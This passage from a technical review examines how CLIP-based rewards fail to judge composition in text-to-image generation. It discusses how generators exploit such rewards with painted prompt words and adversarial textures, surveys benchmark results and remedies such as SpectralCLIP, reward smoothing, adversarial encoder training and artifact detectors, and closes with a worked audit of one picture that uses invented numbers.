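| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Random numbers | 25 | 25 | 16.67 |

The human scores come from crowd workers who saw one photograph and one caption at a time and said whether the two matched. CLIP beat chance on the text score, but neither it nor any other model that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on the image or group score.

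The exceptions fit the bag-of-words account. In 26 examples, the reordering changes the words themselves, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's text score on these was 80.8, slightly above the human score of 76.9, but it was only 22.8 when the captions swapped relations between the same objects.

Winoground tests more than composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 per cent of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent contained unusual text. These examples can't account for CLIP's result. Even if CLIP had failed all of them and the two groups didn't overlap, its image score on the remaining 68 per cent would be about 15, still well below chance.

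It may seem odd that CLIP does so much worse than random numbers. The reason becomes clearer when one separates three things that affect the four similarities. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the correct pairs outscore the wrong ones:

$$\Delta=s(x_1,c_1)+s(x_2,c_2)-s(x_1,c_2)-s(x_2,c_1)$$

Let $m_x$ be the difference between the two photographs' scores, averaged over both captions, and let $m_c$ be the difference between the two captions' scores, averaged over both photographs. Then the model gets the text score exactly when $\Delta/2>|m_c|$ and the image score exactly when $\Delta/2>|m_x|$.

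So the same small sensitivity to composition, $\Delta$, has to outweigh a different term in each test. Two captions with the same words probably have similar vectors, which keeps $m_c$ small. Two photographs differ in lighting, background, style and many other ways, so $m_x$ can be much larger. When it outweighs $\Delta$, CLIP picks the same photograph for both captions. Thrush and colleagues leave the reason for the gap open, but suggest that text encoders may be stronger than image encoders.

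Their results on photographs from a single series give some support to that suggestion. These photographs usually show the same people against a similar background, so $m_x$ should be small, yet CLIP's image score was zero and its text score 8.7. The encoder seems to have captured little of what differed between the photographs.

### One arrangement for both prompts

For a generator in training, the image score is the one that matters. Suppose that CLIP gives these similarities, which are invented:

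| Prompt | Picture of a red cube on a blue ball | Picture of a blue cube on a red ball |
|---|---|---|
| "a red cube on a blue ball" | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| "a blue cube on a red ball" | 0.297 | 0.307 |

Each picture scores highest with its own caption (compare the scores within each column), so a benchmark such as ARO would count both as successes for CLIP. But the second picture scores higher than the first in both rows, so a generator gets more reward by drawing the blue cube for both prompts.

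In the earlier model of training pressure, a difference of −0.006 at a pressure of $\lambda=200$ multiplies the odds of the right picture by $e^{-1.2}\approx 0.30$. A generator that drew the first prompt correctly 50 per cent of the time would then do so only 23 per cent of the time. On the second prompt, its success rate would rise from 50 to 88 per cent. The average over the two prompts would rise from 50 to about 56 per cent, which could hide the decline on the first.

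A reward that can't separate a prompt from its swap therefore can't train the generator to match the arrangement to the prompt. It may still favour one arrangement, perhaps the one more common in photographs, and will then push the images for both prompts towards it. If a scorer ignored word order completely, the two rows of the table would be identical, and the wrong picture would score higher for one of the two prompts unless the pictures tied.

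Unlike the two exploits, drawing the wrong arrangement usually earns the generator no extra reward. The reward fails to correct a mistake the generator was already making, and the more training relies on CLIP, the longer such mistakes can persist.

### A written list of the prompt's words

A scorer that mostly checks for words should also reward a list of them. If "red cube blue ball" has nearly the same text vector as the full prompt, a generator that paints those four words anywhere in the picture, in any order, should get most of the bonus it would get for painting the whole sentence. The experiment with shuffled captions supports the premise about text vectors, since shuffling a caption barely affected matching. The conclusion about painted words is an inference, because none of the studies of typographic attacks or of lettering in generated pictures compares a sentence with a shuffled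 copy of the same words.

An easy test would be to print a prompt on one copy of a picture in its normal order and on another with the words shuffled, then compare how much each version raises the picture's CLIP similarity to the prompt. If the gains were equal, a generator would need no grammar to exploit the reward. It could then start getting the bonus much earlier in training, when it can spell single words but not sentences.

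CLIP's weakness at judging composition may also increase the relative reward for lettering. For example, four pictures generated for the cube prompt might all show a cube and a ball. Two have the right arrangement and score 0.300. One has the wrong arrangement and scores 0.301. The last has the wrong arrangement and the word "cube" on the wall, and scores 0.330. GRPO would give them advantages of −0.60, −0.60, −0.53 and 1.73, so training would discourage both correct pictures and reinforce only the one with lettering. These scores are invented too, though the bonus of 0.03 is close to the drop in score from erasing caption words in web images.

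Fixing a scorer's weakness in composition wouldn't remove the generator's incentive to write words in the image. A scorer that handled word order perfectly could still give a higher score to an image with the prompt printed in it, provided the words were in the right order. A developer would have to test for each weakness separately.

### A limit of geometry or a fault in the match

Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training could fully repair CLIP's grasp of composition, because the problem lies in comparing two single vectors by their angle. They describe a simplified world with a limited number of distinct objects, each of which has one typical picture and one name. They then list what an ideal set of vectors would have to do. Write $v(\cdot)$ for the vector of a picture and $u(\cdot)$ for the vector of a text. A picture of two objects $x$ and $y$ has to match the name of either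 one better than the name of an absent object $z$:

$$v(x,y)\cdot u(x)>v(x,y)\cdot u(z)$$

And if $a$ and $b$ are attributes such as red and blue, the two ways of pairing them with the objects have to give different vectors:

$$v(x_a,y_b)\cdot v(x_b,y_a)<1$$

Similar conditions cover spatial relations and negation. Kang and colleagues argue that any set of vectors that satisfies the basic conditions on objects must violate those on attributes, relations and negation.

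The argument starts by asking where to put a picture of objects 1 and 2. They choose the unit vector that is as close as possible to the vectors of those two objects and as far as possible from all the others:

$$v_{12}=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ v\cdot\Big(v_1+v_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M}v_j\Big)=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ v\cdot\Big(2v_1+2v_2-\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_j\Big)$$

If the vectors of all $M$ objects cancel out, the last sum vanishes and the best vector for a picture of two objects points along the sum of their vectors, $v_1+v_2$. If each colour also contributes a fixed vector, a red cube with a blue ball and a blue cube with a red ball both get red + cube + blue + ball, so the sum doesn't show which object has which colour.

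Kang and colleagues justify the cancellation by saying that random vectors in many dimensions are spread roughly symmetrically. But the sum of $M$ random unit vectors has a length of about $\sqrt M$, which is about 23 for 512 objects, far longer than $2v_1+2v_2$. The vectors could be arranged so that they cancel, but that is an extra assumption.

The more important objection is that the condition on objects only requires some similarities to be larger than others, but the argument considers only the single point that satisfies it best. Many nearby points satisfy it too. One could move the vector for the red cube and blue ball slightly in one direction, move the vector for the blue cube and red ball slightly in another, and still recognize all the objects. So the argument is more convincing as a demonstration that the best-scoring arrangement of vectors loses track of which color goes with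 which object than as a demonstration that every arrangement must.

The geometry could still matter a great deal in practice, because a slight move changes the score only slightly, and Winoground suggests that the differences between any two pictures easily outweigh that change.

The rival explanation is that each encoder keeps the information about who does what to whom, and only the comparison between picture and text loses it. Kang and colleagues' own fix supports a version of this. They take the vectors that CLIP computes for each patch of the picture and each piece of the text, before it condenses them into one vector for the picture and one for the text, and calculate the similarity of every patch to every piece. A small two-layer network then turns these similarities into a score. This method did better than CLIP-like models on a wide range of benchmarks with the encoders unchanged,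 so the patch and text vectors must contain some of the information. The result doesn't show whether the two final vectors still contain it, and the small network also received training that plain CLIP did not.

Winoground includes a similar comparison using FLAVA, a vision-language model that can score an image-caption pair either by comparing two separate vectors, as CLIP does, or with extra layers in which word and image features interact. The extra layers raised the text score from 25.3 to 32.3 and the image score from 13.5 to 20.5. However, the image score was still below chance, and several other models with interacting layers did worse than CLIP.

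Fine-tuning on captions with swapped words has also raised CLIP's ARO scores without changing the cosine comparison. This is hard to reconcile with a strict geometric limit, though Hsieh and colleagues' warning about such gains applies. Most likely, all three stages lose information about arrangement: the encoders keep less of it than of content, the condensed vectors keep less of it than the patches do, and the cosine uses little of what remains. The most direct test would be to train two simple classifiers to identify which object has which colour, one using only CLIP's image vectors and the other only its text vectors. If both did well where CLIP's similarity failed, a developer could keep the encoders and replace only the comparison.

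### Optimized for CLIP, judged by something else

Based on the benchmarks, raising CLIP similarity should help a generator include the right things but do little to help it arrange them correctly. We can partly test this prediction by looking at runs that maximize CLIP similarity and are then evaluated on a different measure.

The most favourable results come from *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where optimizing each picture's path for CLIPScore also raised VQAScore, the measure based on a multimodal language model. The paper also includes a much weaker form of optimization, which draws ten pictures and keeps the one with the highest CLIPScore. Both methods used the same 400 prompts:

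| Generator | Pictures | CLIPScore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | unaltered | 29.46 | 83.94 |
| | best of ten | 32.04 | 87.35 |
| | optimized path | 45.62 | 88.60 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | unaltered | 30.78 | 82.60 |
| | best of ten | 33.29 | 85.40 |
| | optimized path | 44.46 | 87.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | unaltered | 28.98 | 70.36 |
| | best of ten | 32.71 | 79.47 |
| | optimized path | 44.56 | 83.14 |

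Choosing the best of ten achieved 59 to 73 per cent of the full gain in VQAScore with only 16 to 24 per cent of the gain in CLIPScore. On Stable Diffusion 3, the last 13.6 points of CLIPScore came with a gain of only 1.25 points in VQAScore. The first few points of CLIPScore therefore seem to reflect mostly real improvement, and most of the rest probably comes from features that CLIP scores too highly. If the scores are cosines multiplied by 100, the optimized pictures reach about 0.45, higher than any Hessel and colleagues saw with real photographs and captions.

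The other measures hardly changed. On Stable Diffusion 3, HPSv2 went from 29.71 to 29.66 and PickScore from 22.33 to 22.32. This is evidence that the pictures didn't get worse, but weaker evidence that the 55 per cent rise in CLIPScore reflected a real improvement.

The method also has a safeguard that pulls each step of the path back towards the generator's own prediction. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward, removing the safeguard raised HPSv2 further, from 40.75 to 44.49, but lowered VQAScore from 79.20 to 71.42. FID, which measures how far pictures are from real photographs, worsened from 131 to 236.

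VQAScore is also an imperfect measure, because written words can mislead multimodal language models too. The paper doesn't count how often lettering appears in the optimized pictures. Its 400 prompts are general requests rather than pairs that differ only in composition, so the VQAScore gain could come entirely from pictures that include more of the right objects.

GenEval is more specific because it gives a separate score for each kind of check. In 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, used reward backpropagation to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on one reward at a time:

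| GenEval check | Before training | CLIP | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Counting | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Colours | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Position | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Which object has which colour | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

After training on plain CLIP similarity, the generator could no longer reliably draw even a single requested object. Ba and colleagues call this a training collapse. They don't report the collapsed generator's CLIP score, so it is unclear whether the generator had learned to score highly with meaningless pictures or the training had broken down.

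The two columns for CLIP-derived preference models are more useful for judging arrangement. Neither PickScore nor HPSv2 changed the position score by more than 0.02, although positions were by far the generator's weakest point. PickScore made the generator worse at assigning colours to objects. These results fit rewards that barely respond to arrangement, but the run may also have been too short for the generator to learn positions from any reward.

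The student project also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CLIPScore with reinforcement learning, in a single pass over 5,600 prompts. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about attributes, numbers and relations, no category's score changed by more than 0.014. The CLIPScore reward hardly rose during training, so the run does not show how a large rise in CLIPScore would affect composition.

### Richer pictures with lower scores

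CLIP-based scores can also fall when a picture improves. Ba and colleagues took short prompts written by users and had a language model expand them with further detail. They generated pictures from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and then scored all the pictures against the short prompts:

| Score | Pictures from short prompts | Pictures from expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.340 | 0.326 |
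| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.555 | 6.780 |

The Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, went up, and every score that compares the picture with the prompt went down. Ba and colleagues call this a scoring paradox and explain it with information theory. They split the information in a picture $v$ into a part it shares with the text $t$ and a part that the text doesn't mention, and treat CLIP similarity as roughly

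$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information and a plain picture contains 16, of which 8 are shared with the prompt. The ratio is $8/\sqrt{160}\approx 0.63$. A richer picture with 25 units, of which 9 are shared, gets $9/\sqrt{250}\approx 0.57$. The richer picture depicts more of the prompt but scores lower, because the extra detail increases the denominator by a larger factor than the numerator.

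The formula illustrates the idea, but nothing in CLIP's training makes a cosine equal to this ratio. The lower scores could also be accurate, because a generator that has to draw a dozen extra details may draw the original subject smaller or less clearly, and the image would then match the short prompt less well.

The evidence that people prefer the richer pictures to the same degree is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. Ba and colleagues built a dataset from expanded prompts in which the richer picture counts as better by design, not because people voted on each pair. CLIP scored the richer picture higher in 52.8 per cent of comparisons, close to chance, while PickScore did so in 75.4 per cent. The human choices in PickScore's training therefore seem to have removed much of the bias, even though its average in the table fell slightly.

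In a separate test, ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred pictures from a generator trained on Ba and colleagues' image-only preference score over those from the original generator in 70.9 per cent of comparisons. This shows that people like what the score rewards, but not that they would have marked the richer pictures as a better match to the short prompts.

Training a generator on CLIP risks steadily pushing it to leave things out. If a forest behind the fox lowers the similarity to "a fox", the generator can raise its reward by leaving the background empty. This would fit the missing backgrounds that Liang and colleagues saw in their reward-trained pictures. The fall of 0.014 is less than half of the 0.035 that printed caption words added to the similarity scores of web images. The two figures may come from different versions of CLIP, but they suggest that a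 generator could lose less by adding detail than it could gain by writing the prompt over it.

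## Trials of altered rewards and added checks

If a CLIP-based score causes an exploit, changing only the score should make the exploit disappear. Such trials are better evidence of cause than counts of flaws in finished pictures, because the generator or its training data can also cause flaws. The VQGAN+CLIP experiment with the spelling-removing projection was one of these trials. Other researchers have filtered the encoder's output, smoothed the reward, retrained the encoder or added a second judge.

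### CLIPstyler and SpectralCLIP

CLIPstyler is a program that repaints a photograph in a style the user describes in words, such as "pop art". It trains a small network for each photograph. Write $x_c$ for the photograph, $x_s$ for the repainted version and $t$ for the style text. With $v$ and $u$ as CLIP's image and text encoders, the main loss is

$$L=1-\cos\big(v(x_s)-v(x_c),\ u(t)-u(\text{Photo})\big)$$

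CLIPstyler uses a loss that is lowest when the change in the image vector points the same way as the change in the text vector from "Photo" to the style text. It applies this loss to many small crops as well as to the whole picture.

In *SpectralCLIP*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of artefact in CLIPstyler's results. For "pop art", CLIPstyler wrote the word "pop" all over the picture and added red lips and faces. For "rosy-color oil painting", it put roses in the sky, the mountains and the trees, and for styles named after an artist, it wrote the artist's name. The words are a clear case of prompt-word rendering. The lips and roses aren't adversarial features, because a person can see how they relate to the text. The repetition probably comes from the crops, since each crop can lower the loss with its own word or rose.

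SpectralCLIP changes only the image vector. ViT-B/32 outputs 50 vectors, one for the class token and 49 for the patches, which Xu and colleagues line up row by row. They treat each component of these vectors as a signal of 50 values, $x_0$ to $x_{49}$, and rewrite it as a sum of cosine waves with the coefficients

$$f_m=\sum_{i=0}^{49}x_i\cos\left[\frac{\pi m}{50}\left(i+\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

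A low $m$ corresponds to slow changes along the sequence and a high $m$ to fast ones. The researchers set some of the coefficients to zero, convert the rest back into 50 vectors, and use the altered class token as the image vector.

The 50 coefficients fall into five bands: 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and 16–49. Xu and colleagues chose three filters, which remove the first band, the first two bands, and the first, second and fourth bands. For each style, they tried the filters on one photograph, judged the results by eye, and used the best filter on all the remaining photographs. They removed only the first band for "digital art" and three bands for "outsider art".

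They explain the effect by saying that artefacts repeat at a certain scale, which matches certain waves. The details are doubtful. By the formula, wave $m$ repeats every $100/m$ positions, four times the period they give, so they match bands to the wrong artefact sizes. All three filters also remove the constant wave, $m=0$, which just subtracts the average of all 50 vectors from the class token. A simpler possibility is therefore that the filters work partly by discounting whatever appears all over the picture, such as a word repeated in every crop.

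To measure the lettering, Xu and colleagues repainted 100 photographs in each of four styles and compared the results with the style text. They used plain CLIP similarity and also the "learn to spell" projection, which responds mainly to written words:

| Style | CLIP similarity, plain CLIPstyler | CLIP similarity, SpectralCLIP | Spelling similarity, plain CLIPstyler | Spelling similarity, SpectralCLIP |
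|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.441 |
| Pop art | 0.315 | 0.287 | 0.419 | 0.353 |
| Visionary art | 0.322 | 0.278 | 0.527 | 0.397 |
| Outsider art | 0.314 | 0.255 | 0.571 | 0.360 |

Spelling similarity fell by 9 to 37 per cent. Plain similarity fell by 5 to 19 per cent, as expected if the artefacts had inflated it, but a weaker style would also lower it.

Xu and colleagues then asked 30 people to choose between three versions of each picture. Each person answered 12 questions about overall quality and 12 about freedom from artefacts, which makes 360 choices for each task:

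| Encoder output used by CLIPstyler | Best overall | Most free of artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 34.44% | 19.45% |
| CLIP without spelling directions | 10.28% | 6.11% |
| SpectralCLIP | 55.28% | 74.44% |

The second question also covered how well each picture preserved the photograph, so it doesn't measure artefacts alone. That may be why the version without spelling directions came last, although it contained less lettering than plain CLIP. It also still had the stray objects, which suggests that the words and the objects depend on different parts of the score, and that removing CLIP's ability to read fixes only the words.

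The trial is good evidence that the score caused the artefacts, because the network, the loss and the settings stayed the same. It is less convincing as a remedy, because somebody has to look at the pictures to choose the filter, and Xu and colleagues say they don't know why different styles need different filters. For VQGAN+CLIP, they removed only the fourth band, and none of their style filters removes that band alone. The written strings largely disappeared in the examples they show, but they give no count. A developer who trains a generator on thousands of different prompts can't choose a filter by eye for each one.

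### Smoothing the reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack by the generator on its reward model. A reward is "sharp" at a picture if a tiny change to the picture can lower the score a lot. The paper's claim is that in such places the reward gradient points towards features that mean nothing to a person. The remedy is to replace the reward with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the picture:

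$$\tilde r(x,c)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho}r(x+\delta,c)\approx r\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\lVert\nabla_x r\rVert},\,c\right)\approx r(x,c)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla_x r(x,c)\rVert$$

The last expression is a linear approximation, which shows that the method in effect penalizes steepness in the reward. In practice, training shifts the image slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the generator. It also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model.

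The direct evidence for the claim is that sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward during training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. Since the measurements come from successive points in training, sharpness and quality may both have changed as training went on without one affecting the other.

The trials with and without smoothing are stronger evidence. These are the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts, with HPSv2 as the training reward:

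| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV, smoothed | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, smoothed | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL, smoothed | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 | 21.34 | 0.477 |
| DRTune, smoothed | 31.16 | 21.52 | 0.540 |

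Smoothing raised every score, including HPSv2.1, the trained reward. If smoothing had only blocked an exploit, the trained reward would probably have ended lower, so smoothing seems to make training more effective in general. The hacking in these runs was also mild without smoothing, since PickScore fell by at most 0.06 and ImageReward rose every time.

Seventeen people compared pictures from two larger generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the smoothed versions 57 to 65 per cent of the time for looks and 57 to 68 per cent for how well they matched the prompt. According to the paper, this study is too small for firm conclusions.

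The best value of $\rho$ was 0.01. If that is the length of the change over a whole 512-by-512-pixel picture, as the formula implies, a typical pixel value moves by about 0.00001, hundreds of times less than one brightness level. It is surprising that so small a step helps. It certainly can't remove a written word or make it less legible. Smoothing might even increase the relative reward for lettering, because it penalizes fragile textures but not sturdy letters. The paper doesn't test this.

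Smoothing also needs the reward gradient, so it can't be applied directly to reinforcement learning. The nearest equivalent that needs only reward scores is to average the reward over randomly altered copies of the picture, as *FuseDream* did.

### Encoders trained on adversarial images

Another approach is to retrain the encoder so that small changes no longer fool it. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, fine-tuned the image encoder of ViT-B/32 on pictures that they had altered to match their captions as badly as possible:

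$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,c)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 1.5}\ \ell\big(v_\theta(x+\delta),\,u(c)\big)$$

The inner step searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the matching loss $\ell$, and the outer step trains the encoder to match the altered picture to its caption. The limit of 1.5 corresponds to about one brightness level per pixel value. After this training, the gradient for a caption showed shapes related to it, while plain CLIP's gradient looked like noise.

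They then put the new encoder, also called CLIPAG, into existing programs without changing anything else. One was CLIPDraw, which adjusts a set of curves to raise a drawing's CLIP similarity to a prompt. For 100 prompts, two other CLIP models that had played no part in the optimization tried to pick the right prompt for each drawing:

| Guiding encoder | Random alterations | Correct, ConvNeXt model | Correct, ViT-H/14 model |
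|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

Guessing would give 1 per cent, so the other models could detect practically nothing of the prompt in the drawings that plain CLIP guided without random alterations. This is strong evidence of adversarial features. Changing only the encoder removed part of the problem, but keeping the old encoder and adding random alterations helped more. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) concludes that the gradients alone still aren't informative enough to produce realistic pictures from single views.

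With VQGAN+CLIP, similarity measured by the ViT-H/14 model improved only slightly, from 33.4 to 34.3 over 100 captions. VQGAN's decoder already limits what can appear in a picture, which may leave less for a better encoder to fix.

Ganz and Elad also used CLIPAG to make pictures by adjusting pixels directly, with no generator. Across 30,000 captions, these pictures reached a CLIPScore of 34.7, above the 33.2 of CogView, a generator with 4 billion parameters. But their FID, which measures distance from real photographs, was worse, at 42.3 compared with 27.1 for CogView. Ganz and Elad suspect that this is due to the encoder's bias towards colourful, artistic pictures. A scorer with better gradients can still favour pictures that look less like photographs.

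Adversarial training also didn't stop the lettering. One picture contained a rough spelling of "fiesta", and another contained "town" and "tower", all words from the captions. This is expected because the training teaches the encoder to ignore changes of about one brightness level, and a legible word is a far bigger change. Written words and adversarial features therefore need separate remedies.

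Robustness of this kind usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the encoder has to stop using features that are useful but fragile. Ganz and Elad worried that fine-tuning on far less data than the original 400 million pairs would make the encoder lose what it had learned. To limit this, they froze the text encoder and allowed only small changes to the pictures. But they don't report how well CLIPAG recognizes ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how much accuracy it lost, if any. Better drawings don't show that accuracy was preserved, since an encoder could guide a drawing of a dog well and still confuse two breeds. Before using such an encoder as a reward, a developer would have to check both its recognition accuracy and its agreement with human choices between pictures.

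### Hard negatives for word order

Neither smoothing nor adversarial training teaches an encoder who does what to whom. The usual remedy is to train with hard negatives, wrong captions that differ from the right one only in arrangement. If $c_i'$ is a copy of caption $c_i$ with two nouns or colours swapped, the loss for picture $x_i$ becomes

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_i,c_k)/\tau}+e^{s(x_i,c_i')/\tau}}$$

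An encoder that ignores word order gives $c_i$ and $c_i'$ the same similarity, so the right caption gets a probability of at most one half and the loss can't fall below $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If the encoder learns to score the right caption 0.05 higher, at a logit scale of 100, the swapped caption adds less than 0.01 to the loss. Ordinary batches impose no such penalty for ignoring word order because they rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different order.

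This kind of training has raised scores on ARO, though Hsieh and colleagues found that the real benefit was much smaller. It also trains the encoder only to choose between captions, while a reward is used to choose between pictures. Training the encoder to do that would require pairs of pictures that differ only in arrangement. These are rare on the web, so someone would have to make them, for example with a 3D graphics program.

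Hard negatives could also make the reading problem worse. If a training picture has its caption printed in it, the easiest way to reject the swapped caption is to read the words in order. An encoder trained this way on web images might reward a whole printed sentence in the right order more than plain CLIP does. This is only an inference. Erasing printed text from the pictures before training should prevent the effect.

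### A judge for artefacts

A developer can also leave the score as it is and add a second one that penalizes known failures. Hong and colleagues examined pictures from generators trained on several rewards and listed the failures they found. The list includes garish colours, bare scenes built around one object, distorted shapes, duplicated limbs and merged bodies, but not written text.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains artefacts. The reward is the probability it gives to "no", as a share of the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

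$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Only the question changes, not the model's weights. An automatic procedure rewrites the question over several rounds, using examples that the current version gets wrong, and needs only about 200 labelled pictures. Hong and colleagues give an example of a final question, which lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles, but doesn't mention lettering either.

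On the 202 pairs of pictures with and without defects, ArtifactReward chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for ImageReward, the best of the other rewards. The 80 per cent may be too high if some of the same pictures were used to tune the question.

Hong and colleagues also trained the generator Janus-Pro-7B on HPS with and without the new reward. GPT-4o then rated pictures for the prompts of WISE, a benchmark that requires some general knowledge:

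| Version of Janus-Pro-7B | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS made the pictures prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompts. Adding ArtifactReward, which measures realism but not faithfulness, more than reversed the loss of realism but recovered only about half of the loss of faithfulness. By the same logic, it would do little to stop generators from writing prompt words in their images. The word "fox" painted neatly on a wall has no lighting or blending errors, and a generator that is no longer rewarded for distorted shapes might produce lettering instead.

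Ban and colleagues did find text when they audited 205 bad results from a version of FLUX.2-dev that they had trained without any check for exploits. The generator repeatedly wrote garbled or unrequested text, in one example on a napkin, and drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for an illustration.

They then trained again with a detector for each problem. If a detector flagged a picture, it cancelled any positive preference reward. This is a milder version of deleting text from SVG drawings before scoring them. A flagged picture also keeps its separate reward from a vision-language model for showing what the prompt asked for. The generator can therefore still gain reward by adding lettering if the lettering causes that model to classify an object as present.

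A language-model judge compared the results with pictures from the untrained FLUX.2-dev. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained version won, using either PickScore or the preference model that Ban and colleagues built themselves:

| Training reward | Own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and prompt checks | 64.2% | 58.1% |
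| The same, detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| The same, detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto worked much better than an added reward, probably because a generator can increase an added reward by improving its detector score alone. But overall the veto did no better than using no detectors. Clean lettering accounted for 9 per cent of the wins with the veto and 3 per cent without it, so text seems to have improved while something else got worse. Averaging the weights of the versions with and without detectors gave the best win rates, 66.0 and 62.6 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, and win rates don't measure how often garbled text appeared.

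Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev on a published mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with extra stages for object checks and requested text. That version won only 29.0 per cent of its comparisons with the original model. Training this strong generator on a mixture of CLIP-based rewards evidently made its pictures worse by the judge's assessment, but the trial doesn't show which reward was responsible.

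A fixed detector catches only the exploits its designers anticipated. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) instead trains the reward adversarially against the generator, which addresses the weakness that Freiberger and colleagues found in a single round of retraining. The paper reports a 70 per cent win rate for image quality with PickScore as the reward, but notes that optimizing PickScore still tended to lower image quality, so the method didn't fully remove the reward's bias.

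### A worked audit of one picture

A developer who suspects an exploit can test a finished picture without training anything. Suppose the prompt is "a dog chasing a cat". After training on CLIP similarity, the generator draws a dog and a cat standing on a lawn, with the words "DOG" and "CAT" on a fence behind them. The picture it made before training, from the same prompt and the same random noise, has no words. All the numbers below are invented:

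| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 0.262 | 0.338 | 0.076 |
| Fence painted over in both pictures | 0.259 | 0.301 | 0.042 |
| Painted over, second encoder | 0.231 | 0.242 | 0.011 |
| Painted over, slight blur | 0.252 | 0.264 | 0.012 |
| Painted over, "a cat chasing a dog" | 0.260 | 0.303 | 0.043 |

The first row shows only that the score rose. Painting over the words reduces the gain from 0.076 to 0.042, so the words account for about 0.034, or 45 per cent, of the gain. Painting over the same area in the earlier picture controls for the change in score that covering part of any picture can cause. This check relies on OCR to find the words, so it misses badly misspelled or decorative letters and can't detect meaningless textures.

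The remaining tests use the painted-over pictures to keep the written words from affecting the results. With a second encoder, which has different training data and a different design, the gain is only 0.011. If its similarities cover about the same range as the first encoder's, most of the remaining 0.042 is probably specific to the first encoder. If the words were not painted over, this test could easily miss their effect, because most CLIP models recognize written words. Even with the words painted over, the test misses any texture that fools both encoders.

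A slight blur cuts the remaining gain by about 70 per cent, to 0.012, so that share depends on fine detail. Together with the second encoder's result, this points to an adversarial feature. The blur result alone would be weaker evidence, because real fur and whiskers are also fine detail. The blur test also misses large letters, which stay legible, and coarse patterns like those that the search through Stable Diffusion's decoder found.

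In the last row, the caption with the roles swapped scores 0.303, slightly more than the 0.301 for the real prompt. The scores are therefore no evidence that the dog is chasing the cat, and in this image neither animal is chasing the other. This check misses both exploits, because written nouns or a texture can raise the scores for both captions equally. If the fence had read "DOG CHASING CAT" and nobody had painted over it, a CLIP model that read the words in order might even have scored the real prompt higher because of the writing alone.

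A gain of 0.01 on one picture can be misleading, because ordinary pictures for the same prompt often differ by at least that much. Averaging the gains from the same five tests over a few hundred prompts would be much more reliable and would take only a few thousand passes through the encoders.
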